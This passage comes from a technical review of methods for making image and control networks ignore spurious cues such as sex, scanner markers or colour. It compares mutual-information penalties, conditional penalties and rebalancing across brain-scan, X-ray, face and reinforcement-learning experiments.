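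Fay and colleagues first tested MIMM, the single-attribute method that Müller and Berens's set-up follows, in 2023. They trained it to predict sex from 8,326 brain scans from two large health studies, UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO). They arranged the data so that 90 per cent of the women came from UK Biobank and 90 per cent of the men from NAKO. When they reversed this pattern, a network without the mutual-information penalty lost 15 percentage points of accuracy, while MIMM lost less than 0.1. The label that each half of the representation was not meant to encode could be predicted with 54 per cent accuracy with MIMM and about 63 per cent without the penalty.

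Real datasets have more than one spurious correlation. For MIMM-X, Fay and colleagues planted two at once in the first two experiments. In the first, a network classified people as under 51 or over 57 from one slice of a brain scan, and both sex and the study of origin followed age in 90 per cent of the training images. In the second, pleural effusion followed sex and age. In the third, they planted only the correlation with sex, but also had the network separate age and the presence of other lung diseases, which kept their natural distributions. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent on validation data with the training correlation, on inverted data and on balanced data.

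| Method | Brain scans, two planted cues | X-rays, two planted cues | X-rays, one planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.3 / 27.2 / 70.2 | 82.6 / 42.6 / 64.0 | 85.4 / 57.4 / 71.5 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 / 81.9 / 87.3 | 77.7 / 70.3 / 76.4 | 74.2 / 69.4 / 71.4 |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 / 41.7 / 73.4 | 87.8 / 42.2 / 69.0 | 87.0 / 54.9 / 70.9 |
| MIMM, one cue at a time | 74.4 / 45.7 / 58.9 | 87.2 / 51.0 / 71.4 | – |
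| MIMM-X | 84.2 / 82.8 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 70.4 / 76.5 | 81.7 / 70.2 / 72.9 |

In the first row, the unpenalised network relies on the shortcut and classifies 96.3 per cent of the validation scans correctly but only 27.2 per cent of the inverted ones, far worse than guessing. MIMM, which penalises only one of the two attributes, does not solve the problem, as its accuracy on inverted brain scans is 45.7 per cent.

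MIMM-X adds two components besides the penalty. One is the loss scaling that gives more weight to tasks the network still finds hard. The other is an attention module, a set of learned weights that decides how strongly each nuisance block counts when the network predicts the nuisance attributes. Without the penalty, these two additions raise inverted accuracy on the brain scans only from 27.2 to 42.9 per cent, so most of the improvement to 82.8 requires the penalty. But the penalty fails without the additions:

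| MIMM-X on brain scans | Validation | Inverted | Study identified from nuisance part (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 46.3 | 54.0 | 99.2 |
| Attention module only | 94.2 | 33.2 | 54.6 |
| Loss scaling only | 85.6 | 74.2 | 98.2 |
| Both | 84.2 | 82.8 | 100 |

The top two rows seem to show the two ways of making MI small by leaving one part of the representation with little information. With neither addition, the network identifies the study almost perfectly but predicts age at about chance, as it would if the task subspace were constant. With the attention module alone, the nuisance part barely identifies the study, so the penalty has little MI left to reduce, and the age classifier goes back to using the shortcut.

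A rough calculation shows why the loss scaling could rescue the task. Suppose that sex and study each follow age in 90 per cent of scans, and that the exceptions for sex are different scans from the exceptions for study. Together they then share 0.51 nats with age. At λ = 1.5, the value Fay and colleagues report, an encoder that puts every label in its proper block incurs a penalty of 0.77. An encoder with a constant task block incurs no penalty and a classification loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so its total is lower. With the scaling, the neglected age task counts up to 1.39 times as much, which raises the constant block's loss to 0.96 and gives the proper encoder the lower total. If the exceptions for sex and study were always the same scans, the penalty would be only 0.55 and the proper encoder would have the lower total even without scaling, so the explanation depends on how the planted patterns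 overlap. The same arithmetic does not explain the failure with the attention module alone. Leaving both nuisance attributes unlearned gives a classification loss of 1.39, well above the 0.77 penalty, so training must have got stuck there.

### Penalty or rebalancing

On the brain scans, the rebalanced network is 7.6 points more accurate than MIMM-X on validation data and 4.7 points more accurate on balanced data. It does practically as well on inverted data, where it is behind by 0.9 points, or about five of the 538 images. Fay and colleagues credit MIMM-X with the best generalisation because its accuracy drops by only 1.4 points from validation to inverted data, against 9.9 for rebalancing. For most purposes, though, the rebalanced network is the better choice, even if its accuracy varies more.

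On the X-rays with two planted cues, the comparison reverses. MIMM-X is 8.6 points ahead of rebalancing on validation data, and the two methods are level on the inverted and balanced sets. Judged by the drop, rebalancing would now be the more robust, since it loses 7.4 points and MIMM-X loses 15.9. With one planted cue, MIMM-X leads on all three sets, but by only 0.8 points on inverted data and 1.5 on balanced data. Fay and colleagues give a single figure for each method and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two don't show that either method is better.

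The two methods also differ little in leakage. On the brain scans, probes recovered sex and study with 51.8 and 50.0 per cent accuracy from the task block of MIMM-X, and with 47.6 and 48.1 per cent from the task block of the rebalanced network. On the X-rays with two planted cues, probe accuracy was between 53.9 and 54.9 per cent for both methods. In Müller and Berens's results, by contrast, rebalancing left far more leakage than MINE did.

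The older MIMM has the lowest probe accuracies on the brain scans, 40.4 and 41.4 per cent, but these do not indicate the cleanest removal. If both classes are equally common in the balanced set, reversing the answers of a probe that is right 40.4 per cent of the time makes it right 59.6 per cent of the time. On 1,760 images, that is about eight standard errors from chance. The task block therefore still carried information about the attribute, but the relationship between them had reversed between the probe's training data and its test data.

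Fay and colleagues object to rebalancing mainly because it made their brain-scan training set 224 per cent larger. But in Müller and Berens's timings on X-rays, rebalancing took 2 minutes and MINE took 52. Fay and colleagues add that rebalancing requires knowing the spurious attributes in advance, but MIMM-X requires this too.

A better argument for the penalty is that rebalancing repeats the rare images, which a large network could memorise. With the numbers in the opening X-ray table, rebalancing shows the network each of the 1,092 exceptions about 19 times for every showing of an ordinary image. A network that memorised them would classify new patients of the same kind no better than before. The penalty does not repeat images, but it depends on the same exceptions, because only they can show whether z1 follows the diagnosis or the sex. None of these experiments shows the penalty succeeding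 where too few exceptions remain for rebalancing. Both methods still worked at 98 per cent, the strongest correlation Müller and Berens tried.

### Why the penalty works when exact independence would not

Funke and colleagues proved that two independent subspaces cannot each determine one of two correlated labels. In the brain-scan experiment, MIMM-X's nuisance part identified the study in every validation image, so if its two parts had been independent, its age predictions would have been independent of the study too. In the training data, 90 per cent of images follow the pattern. If the two age groups are equally common, predictions independent of the study can be at most 60 per cent accurate on data with that mix, but MIMM-X reached 84.2 per cent.

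The conclusion does not require the age groups to be exactly equal in size. A 60–40 split would raise the maximum accuracy of an independent classifier only to 67 per cent, and one group would have to make up more than 80 per cent of the images before such a classifier could reach 84.2 per cent. The validation set has only 244 images, but its standard error of 2.3 points is too small to explain a gap of 24 points.

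The same figures also give a lower bound on the remaining MI. If the predictions match age in 84.2 per cent of images, and age departs from the planted pattern in 10 per cent, then the predictions must match the age that the pattern pairs with each image's study in at least 74.2 per cent. With both studies equally common, this implies an MI of at least 0.12 nats between the task block and the nuisance part, so the MI in the training distribution was not zero, whatever MINE estimated during training. For comparison, the MI between the age and study labels is 0.37 nats.

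The experiment with digits gives the same result. When 95 per cent of the images followed the planted correlation, the penalised network of Müller and colleagues reached 93.5 per cent accuracy on validation data. Exact independence would limit accuracy on that data to 55 per cent.

For the X-rays the scores are AUROCs, which need a ceiling of their own. The best score that is independent of sex puts the few healthy men at the bottom of the men's ranking and the few women with effusion at the top of the women's, with the same spread of scores for both sexes. It can then go wrong only when it compares a man with effusion and a healthy woman. Such pairs make up 90.25 per cent of the comparisons in the training mix, and the score orders 55.1 per cent of them correctly. The overall AUROC is 0.9025 × 55.1 + 9.75, or about 59.5. Changing the share of these pairs gives the values for the other mixes:

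| Mix of patients | Best AUROC under exact independence in training | MINE |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 59.5 | 93.8 |
| Balanced | 88.8 | 88 |
| Inverted | 99.9 | 85 |

The first MINE figure comes from Müller and colleagues' 2024 benchmark and the other two from Müller and Berens's 2026 benchmark, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the trend is still informative. A network that had achieved exact independence would over-correct for sex and do best on the inverted data. MINE does slightly worse there, which suggests that the network uses mostly the fluid and still relies a little on sex. If its scores had been independent of sex given the diagnosis, the AUROC would have been the same in all three mixes. On the X-rays, sex can be predicted from the nuisance subspace with only 90 per cent accuracy, which loosens the ceiling somewhat, so the brain scans and digits are the cleaner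 cases.

The probes can find almost no leakage because Müller and Berens, like Fay and colleagues, ran them on balanced data. On such data, a z1 that contains exactly the diagnosis reveals nothing about sex and passes the test. An encoder that had reached exact independence in training would fail, because at the 55 per cent ceiling its over-corrected predictions alone reveal sex with 74 per cent accuracy. MINE's 52 per cent on the X-rays is therefore evidence for something close to independence given the diagnosis, and evidence against the unconditional independence that the penalty is meant to produce.

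Giving the critic only rebalanced batches could in principle remove the contradiction. The penalty would then measure MI in a population where diagnosis and sex are unrelated, and the right encoder could bring it to zero. Neither Müller and Berens nor Fay and colleagues state how they draw the critic's pairs, and the information is also missing from the description that accompanies the code of Müller and colleagues. In *Mutual Information estimator*, Fleuret follows the usual practice of taking true and shuffled pairs from the same sample. On ordinary training batches, this estimates the MI with the planted correlation included. Müller and Berens list MINE with rebalancing as a separate method, which suggests that their plain MINE critic was given the correlated data.

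The most likely explanation, which none of these experiments tested, is that the penalty was too weak to remove the last of the dependence. If MI is estimated exactly, a λ of up to ½ favours the encoder that puts exactly the diagnosis in z1 and the sex in z2, although the MI between them is not zero. Müller and colleagues (2024) used weights of 0.5 and 0.55, at and just above that limit. At 0.55, this encoder has a loss of 0.27, against 0.35 for one with a constant z1.

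A lagging critic may have contributed. If MINE misses part of the dependence that the labels create, the penalty reduces that dependence less than its weight suggests, and the classification loss can preserve information about the diagnosis even at a larger λ. In that case the good results would be partly due to the estimator's errors, and a better critic with the same λ could make the classifier worse.

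Distance correlation is harder to fit into this account. If an encoder puts the diagnosis in z1 and the sex in z2, the distance correlation between them is 0.9 in the X-ray training data and zero after rebalancing. This conflict between penalty and task could explain why the penalty scored 49 on inverted X-rays without rebalancing and 85 with it, and *DISCO* replaces distance correlation with a conditional version. But MINE faces the same conflict, and it scored 85 without rebalancing. The settings of each penalty may matter as much as the dependence measure it uses.

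Two measurements on the finished networks would help to decide whether a light penalty or a lagging critic explains the results. The first is the MI on the training data, estimated by a new critic trained until it stops improving and compared with the estimate used to train the encoder. If a light penalty is the explanation, both estimates should be close to the 0.495 nats that diagnosis and sex share. If the critic lagged, the new estimate should be clearly higher than the one used in training. The second is accuracy for each combination of sex and diagnosis, which would show directly whether the networks classify women with effusion as accurately as men with effusion. Neither Müller and Berens nor Fay and colleagues report either measurement.

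## Training experiments with conditional penalties

In theory, the better penalty for correlations created by selection is one on the conditional mutual information (CMI) between the subspaces, which does not penalise the dependence that correlated labels create. In the best-controlled comparison, on photographs of faces, this penalty halved the error rate for the rarest group. The unconditional penalty reduced that rate almost as much, but on the common groups it produced more than five times as many errors as ordinary training.

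### Shuffling within groups

An unconditional penalty compares true pairs (z1, z2) with pairs whose z2 comes from any other patient. For a conditional penalty, the z2 must come from a patient with the same value of some attribute. Funke and colleagues process each batch as follows:

1. Choose an attribute, such as the diagnosis, and sort the batch by its value.
2. Within each group, keep every patient's z1 and exchange the z2 vectors at random.
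3. Train a discriminator, which also receives the diagnosis, to tell shuffled pairs from true ones. Train the encoder to make it fail.
4. Do the same for the other attribute, sex.

If z1 contains only the diagnosis, the discriminator cannot detect that z2 has been exchanged between patients with the same diagnosis. If z1 also contains sex, an exchange can pair a man's z1 with a woman's z2, which never happens in a true pair. But 95 per cent of the patients with effusion in the X-ray table are men, so only 9.5 per cent of the shuffled pairs in that group are mismatched, and the best possible discriminator is right about 55 per cent of the time. With unconditional shuffling, half the shuffled pairs would be mismatched and the best discriminator would be right 75 per cent of the time. The conditional penalty therefore gives a much weaker signal when z1 contains sex.

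The conditional penalty also takes more computation than the unconditional one, which needs only one shuffle per batch. The computation for the conditional penalty grows linearly with the number of attributes and the number of values each can take. For example, two sexes, two diagnoses and ten hospitals make 14 groups. With ten hospitals, a batch of 50 X-rays has on average only five images from each.

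Continuous attributes are even harder to handle, and Funke and colleagues' method does not cover them. Few patients in a batch have exactly the same age, so most would have no partner to exchange with. Sorting patients into age bands gives them partners, but ages still differ within a band, so the method would penalise some legitimate dependence on age. A designer also could not check the result without further assumptions, because no general test of independence given a continuous variable does better than chance.

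### Overlapping digits and smiling faces

Funke and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side, each a 3 or an 8. In training, the two digits usually matched. Grey patches covered parts of the images to make some digits ambiguous. An 8 with its left side covered can look like a 3, for example, and a network can then use the other digit to predict it. Ordinary training did well without the patches. When the patches were present and the correlation changed, both ordinary training and the unconditional penalty lost accuracy, while accuracy with the conditional penalty was much steadier.

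The experiment with faces used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Funke and colleagues chose 10,260 images in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not, giving a correlation of 0.8 between gender and smiling. They trained a small network to recognise both attributes. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group on validation images with the same correlation.

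| Penalty | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| Unconditional | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Conditional | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

The error rates were similar on photographs with CelebA's natural mix of attributes. The network trained with the conditional penalty misclassified 29 per cent of the non-smiling men, compared with 51 per cent for the network trained without a penalty.

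If both attributes are evenly split, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90 per cent of the images follow the pattern. Weighting the group errors accordingly gives the overall error rate for other mixes:

| Images that follow the pattern (%) | No penalty | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, as in training | 8.2 | 25.3 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 22.8 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 37.4 | 19.3 | 20.7 |

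The unconditional penalty does best when the correlation is reversed and worst on data like the training data. Theory predicts this over-correction for independent subspaces.

Müller and Berens's X-ray networks, trained with MINE and an unconditional penalty, did not over-correct in this way. Funke and colleagues' discriminator may have come closer to enforcing independence. That would fit the suspicion that the X-ray networks did well because their penalty was weak or poorly estimated. But the tasks and networks also differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

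The face experiment isolates the effect of conditioning unusually well. All three networks had the same architecture, and both penalties used a discriminator on shuffled representations, so the main difference between the penalties was which images could exchange subspaces. Funke and colleagues chose the learning rates on validation images with the same correlation as the training images, which cannot have favoured robustness. They report no measure of spread for the group errors, but a related experiment with five networks per method also favoured the conditional penalty. On uncorrelated faces, a score of the mutual information in the representation averaged 0.30 without a penalty, 0.11 with the unconditional penalty and 0.04 with the conditional one.

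In their synthetic classification task, Funke and colleagues inserted the known correct solution instead of training the conditional model, then confirmed that a discriminator could not beat chance on it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the correct solution satisfies the penalty but not that training finds it.

In the face experiment, the conditional network still made two to three times as many errors on the rare groups as on the common ones, so it still partly relied on the correlation. Funke and colleagues also did not compare it with rebalancing. Conditioning clearly beats not conditioning here, but resampling the images might have done as well with less computation.

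### Training with fewer labels

Shuffling within groups of men and women requires gender labels but not smiling labels, so an image with only one of the two can still contribute to the penalty. Funke and colleagues reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513. They removed each attribute's labels separately, so many images had one label or none. Averaged over three runs, the conditional penalty still performed better than the other two objectives when the correlations changed.

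At the lowest setting, only about 26 images would have had both labels, and perhaps three of those would have broken the pattern. Rebalancing requires both labels to identify these rare images, so it would have had almost nothing to resample. Partial labelling may be the best practical reason to use the conditional penalty, although this comparison did not include rebalancing either.

The unconditional penalty did worse than the conditional one even though it can use unlabelled images as well as labelled ones, so the extra data did not make up for the wrong objective.

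### Conditioning on the past instead of a label

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and its observations are usually unlabelled. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), conditioned their penalty on the agent's past instead of a label. The penalty discourages dependence between each feature of the representation and all the others, given that feature's value one step earlier and the action the agent then took.

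Two features of a scene can be correlated because of earlier events, including actions taken in response to both. Conditioning on the full history of one feature and of the actions blocks these indirect links. But Dunion and colleagues condition on only the latest step because longer histories slowed learning.

The previous feature value is continuous, so examples cannot be grouped by exact value. Instead, for each example, the method finds the five others in a batch of 128 with the most similar previous value and action, and exchanges features among them. This increased the running time by 67 per cent on average.

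Conditioning on a feature's previous value has a weakness, because an object's colour does not change during an episode. If two features both record only colour, the previous value of the first already contains everything they share, so the penalty is zero. The penalty can detect colour only where a feature mixes it with something that changes, such as the angle of a pole.

Dunion and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks, each with two versions of the body that the agent controlled. In the first task, one cart was wider and carried a shorter pole, so the two carts needed different movements. In training, one version was blue and the other green in 95 per cent of episodes. They then reversed or removed this correlation and measured the reward before the agent could adapt. The baseline was SVEA, an existing algorithm that trains on altered images to make the agent more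 robust.

| Task | Reversed: SVEA | Reversed: with CMI penalty | Uncorrelated: SVEA | Uncorrelated: with CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 233 | 746 | 372 | 879 |
| Walk | 461 | 794 | 652 | 815 |
| Spin an object | 634 | 940 | 680 | 953 |
| Stand on one leg | 686 | 826 | 527 | 816 |

Dunion and colleagues report an average gain of 77 per cent, which matches the mean of the eight relative gains in the table. The cart task accounts for much of that average, and the median gain is about 52 per cent.

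The penalty also raised rewards during training, before any shift, so not all of this gain is robustness to colour. On the standing task, SVEA scored higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is the opposite of what reliance on colour would produce. Its standard errors there exceed 170 points over five runs, so some runs had probably failed to learn the task.

A second experiment on the cart task separates the effects better. Dunion and colleagues removed the condition from the penalty and changed nothing else, and the agent did worse both in training and after the reversal. A version of Funke and colleagues' method with true labels also did worse, but it had extra classifiers to train, so that result is weak evidence about which condition is better.

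In the cart experiments, the method performed well with correlations from 70 to 95 per cent but deteriorated at 99 per cent, although it still beat SVEA. On 216 unseen colours, the agent's average reward rose from 220 to 692.

### A simple model in place of the nuisance label

Another way to avoid nuisance labels is to guess what the cue is. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2023), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, start from the observation that spurious cues are often easier to learn than the features that matter. They first train a deliberately simple model Ms on the task, such as a linear classifier or a shallow network, in the hope that it will rely on the cue. They then train the final model M to minimise

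CE(y, M(x)) + λ I(M; Ms | y).

The second term discourages M from making the same mistakes as Ms. Both models give yes-or-no predictions, so the CMI can be computed directly from a two-by-two table for each label. Replacing the hard yes-or-no threshold with a steep but smooth curve provides a gradient. There is no critic to fall behind the encoder. (Dunion and colleagues and Vasudeva and colleagues both call their methods CMID, but they have little in common beyond the CMI.)

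The penalty applies only to the final predictions, so the representation can still contain the cue.

On handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training, a model trained in the ordinary way was 16.4 per cent accurate when the colours were reversed. Adding the simple-model penalty raised accuracy to 68.9 per cent, close to the 75 per cent maximum that the deliberately noisy labels allow. With a small patch in one corner as a second cue, accuracy with the penalty was 59.4 per cent. On census records altered so that sex and race predicted income, the penalty raised accuracy from 31.1 to 78.8 per cent when that relationship was reversed.

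Four standard benchmarks test accuracy on the worst-off group, such as waterbirds photographed on land. JTT trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Group DRO uses group labels to train directly for accuracy on the worst-off group. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
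|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| JTT | 93.3 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| Simple-model penalty | 88.6 / 84.3 | 84.5 / 75.3 | 81.4 / 71.5 | 84.2 / 74.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 92.9 / 88.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

The penalty beats ordinary training on every worst group, but JTT, which has no information-theoretic term, beats the penalty on three of the four. Vasudeva and colleagues used group labels on validation data to choose the settings, so a developer without such labels may not get these results.

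The method depends on the simple model learning the cue and little else. Vasudeva and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, where a shallow network could recognise the background with 78 per cent accuracy but the type of bird with only 60 per cent. The assumption fails on CelebA, where a simple network recognised hair colour (the task) with 84 per cent accuracy and gender (the cue) with 88 per cent.

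Vasudeva and colleagues blame this for what they describe as little improvement on CelebA, but their own figures show that worst-group accuracy rose by 28 points over ordinary training, the largest gain of the four benchmarks. The result is weak only compared with JTT and another reweighting method.

The penalty would do more damage if the simple feature were the legitimate one. A shallow network might detect large effusions, which fill much of the lung with white, and miss small ones. The penalty would then push the final network to detect large and small effusions equally often. A perfect network would incur no penalty, but an imperfect one could avoid it by missing large effusions that it would otherwise have found. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that simple features can be relevant and that no method suits every kind of shift.

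The choice of simple model also matters. On Waterbirds, a shallow network worked better than a linear model, which could not recognise the background, or a deep one, which also learned features of the birds.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared their method with ways of reweighting or regrouping the data, but not with an unconditional penalty that used the same simple model, so these comparisons do not show how much conditioning itself helps.

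### Conditions that the network learns

Two recent methods learn the conditioning variable during training. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a third block to the representation for information shared by the task and the sensitive attribute. For example, a moustache is related both to gender and to ratings of attractiveness. The aim is to make the task block and the sensitive block independent given the shared block. A fourth block holds everything else, and a decoder reconstructs the image from all four.

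The published derivation starts from the conditional mutual information (CMI) given the shared block, but the loss that Ma and colleagues minimise drops this condition. They replace the uncertainty about the label given the sensitive and shared blocks with the uncertainty given the sensitive block alone. The result is a lower bound on the term they want to reduce, so lowering it does not guarantee a lower CMI. One classifier predicts the label from the sensitive block, another predicts the sensitive attribute from the task block, and the encoder is trained to make both predictions uncertain. This is close to the older adversarial methods, with a shared block added to hold correlated information. The final classifier also reads the shared block, so the penalty alone does not stop it from using gender.

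Ma and colleagues compared CAD-VAE with six other methods on four image datasets. The closest competitor, FADES, also targets CMI, by grouping examples by their attributes. CAD-VAE was 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than FADES on every dataset. Its difference in error rates between groups with the same label was 1.0 to 1.8 points smaller. On CelebA, the difference was 2.1 points for CAD-VAE and 3.4 for FADES.

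These gains are small, and the CMI term may not have caused them. CAD-VAE also has a loss that controls what enters the shared block and another that encourages the blocks to be independent, so a comparison of complete systems cannot show which part helped.

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, address a problem with conditioning on the label itself. In their example, a network recognises activities from movement data, and the other attribute is the person's identity. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user may rarely walk briskly. Pace is then correlated with identity even among examples labelled "walking", so the conditional penalty pushes the network to discard pace, even though it helps to distinguish a brisk walk from a run. A presentation disparity, such as larger effusions in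 women, would have the same effect.

Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, sorts the examples within each label into clusters by their task features, shuffles only within clusters, and repeats the clustering as the representation improves. They prove that a cluster can still cause a loss of information if it mixes two subtypes of a label that are correlated with the other attribute. For example, a cluster might hold equal numbers of strolls and brisk walks, with user A accounting for three-quarters of the strolls and a quarter of the brisk walks, and user B for the rest. Ordinary shuffling would make all four combinations of user and pace equally common. Weights of 1.5 on the common combinations and 0.5 on the rare ones restore the true proportions. An extra network learns such weights, which also indicate where a cluster should be split.

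Across seven datasets, CoDID outperformed the best competing method by an average of 7.8 per cent in accuracy and 7.9 per cent in macro F1, a score that weights every class equally. These gains are much larger than CAD-VAE's, but CoDID also adds reconstruction, cluster prediction and learned weights to the conditional penalty, so the results are again for the whole system rather than the penalty alone.

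Clustering on the task features can also prevent the penalty from removing a leak. If z1 leaks sex, the patients with effusion may fall into one cluster of men and one of women. Sex is then constant within each cluster, so shuffling within clusters cannot reveal the leak. Hu and Chen argue that splitting one subtype into several clusters loses no information and that further training can correct the split. Keeping that information protects task accuracy, but a split along the nuisance attribute removes the signal that training would need to correct it.

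## Performance in environments that were not built by the experimenter

In a test with a planted correlation, the experimenter reverses or removes only the link between the label and a cue, and the network has trained with labels for that cue. A new hospital, camera or group of users changes several things at once, and nobody has a list of them. Success on a planted correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method will work in a new environment. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to whether it does, but they don't settle the question. One tests on years, languages and universities that were absent from training, but it has no penalty on the mutual information (MI) between parts of a representation. The other two have such a penalty, or a substitute for it, but measure its contribution only on ordinary test data.

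### What changes at a new hospital

Take an X-ray network that has reached the ideal for sex, so that its predictions are independent of sex given the diagnosis. What this guarantees at another hospital depends on what is different there:

| What changes | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The link between sex and diagnosis | Most patients with effusion are now women | Accuracy within each diagnosis, and overall |
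| The share of patients with the diagnosis | An emergency department instead of a screening clinic | Accuracy within each diagnosis |
| The link between another cue and the diagnosis | A different style of marker on the film | Nothing |
| The look of the images | A new scanner | Nothing |
| The meaning of the label | A laboratory test instead of a radiologist's reading | Nothing |

The first two rows assume that X-rays of, say, women with effusion look the same in both places. Müller and Berens's inverted X-ray set meets this condition because its images come from the same collection as the training images, with the same scanners, film markers and labelling rule.

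Such a test can even give a high score to a network that has only moved to another shortcut. Suppose that sex matches the diagnosis in 95 per cent of the training images, that a film marker matches it in 90 per cent, and that a network using only the visible fluid would be right in 85 per cent. A network that uses a single cue will use sex, or the marker if a penalty rules out sex. On a test set inverted for sex alone, the marker still works, so accuracy rises from 5 to 90 per cent and the penalty appears to have worked. At a hospital where the markers are unrelated to the diagnosis, accuracy is 50 per cent. A network that used the fluid would score 85 per cent in both settings, yet the inverted test would rank it below the one that used the marker.

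### Cues that nobody labelled

Real collections contain such markers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, following the design of published systems. All 408 positive images came from a public repository of figures from papers and websites, and all the negatives came from a single US hospital. On radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

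DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the gap. Smaller networks generalised no better. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a change in the meaning of the label did not explain it.

Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions often highlighted the letters that mark left and right on a film, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches did. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

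A designer could have labelled some of these cues, but only after suspecting them, and others are harder to suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast act as shortcuts in COVIDx, another public collection of COVID-19 radiographs. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither shortcut, though they may contain others.

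Testing at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well on external images. The difference in patient positioning also carried over from one of their datasets to the other. A shortcut that works at both hospitals raises the external score, so a good score at one new hospital is weaker evidence than it looks.

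Training on data from several hospitals helps a model ignore a spurious cue only if the cue's link to the label differs between hospitals. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) uses the term "spurious invariant features" for cues that stay stable across the training environments but change in a new one. It adds a penalty on the entropy of the representation given the label, on the assumption that legitimate features vary less within a class than spurious ones. In one synthetic task with six environments, the method reached 90 per cent accuracy and ordinary training 64, although the standard deviations were close to 20 points. With three environments, all five methods compared scored 51 or 52 per cent. On a two-class version of coloured digits, none exceeded 19 per cent.

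### When no training example breaks the correlation

In DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset, the source of an image determines its label. If the source is the nuisance attribute, every remedy from the experiments with planted correlations fails. Making the task subspace independent of the source would also remove information about the diagnosis. A penalty conditional on the diagnosis is zero for every encoder, because all images with the same diagnosis have the same source. Rebalancing repeats images that break the correlation, and this dataset has none. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about methods that hide the source of the data.

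In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine a training set that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The labels describe the background exactly as well as they describe the bird, so nothing in the data identifies which of the two is spurious. More data of the same kind would not help, and the missing information has to come from outside the dataset. Liu and colleagues supply it by naming the broader category, "bird", and using a pretrained model of images and text to direct the network's attention to the bird.

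In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) instead assume that spurious features correlate with the label more strongly than legitimate ones. During training they add noise to each entry of the representation in proportion to its correlation with the label. For small noise, this penalises the classifier's sensitivity to an entry in proportion to the square of that correlation, so an entry with a correlation of 0.9 gets nine times the penalty of one with 0.3. The method needs neither labels for the cue nor examples that break the cue's correlation with the label. But if the disease correlated with the label more strongly than the cue did, the method would discourage the classifier from using the disease.

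Pal and colleagues also tested Chroma-VAE, an earlier method that separates "core" from shortcut features and classifies images by their nearest neighbours in the core part. Most of the robustness disappeared when they replaced the nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. The core part still contained the shortcut at a reduced scale, and these classifiers could scale it up again. A developer who checks a representation only with a nearest-neighbour probe before sharing it with other hospitals could therefore miss a shortcut. Müller and Berens measured leakage with such a probe, so their low figures for MINE would be more convincing if a linear probe had given the same result.

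### Does a penalised network move to another shortcut?

Müller and Berens warn that a network may replace one shortcut with another. This is plausible, given how many cues DeGrave and colleagues found in one kind of image, but they did not remove one cue and measure how much the network then used the rest. Fay and colleagues ran a closer test on brain scans with two planted cues. When they penalised only one cue, the network still used a shortcut, but this does not show that it used the remaining cue more than it would have without the penalty.

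A direct test would be to train one network with a penalty for sex and one without it, swap the film markers as DeGrave and colleagues did, and compare how far the two networks' predictions move. If the penalised network's predictions move further, it has shifted its reliance to the markers.

### Why hiding the hospital can raise the error

A designer with data from several hospitals may treat the hospital itself as the nuisance attribute, to try to cover all its unlabelled cues at once. The penalty then pushes z1, the task subspace, to have the same distribution in every hospital. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that matching the distributions in this way imposes a lower bound on the error when the hospitals differ in how common the disease is.

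Suppose that 50 per cent of patients have effusion at hospital A and 10 per cent at hospital B. If z1 has exactly the same distribution at both, any classifier that uses z1 must diagnose effusion in the same share r of patients at both. Its error rate is then at least |r − 0.5| at A and |r − 0.1| at B, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that makes no mistakes at A is therefore wrong about at least 40 per cent of the patients at B, whereas declaring every patient at B free of effusion would be wrong for only 10 per cent.

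This is the argument that Zhao and Gordon applied to two groups of people, with hospitals in place of the groups. The theorem for environments also covers imperfect alignment:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ ( d(labels) − d(representations) )².

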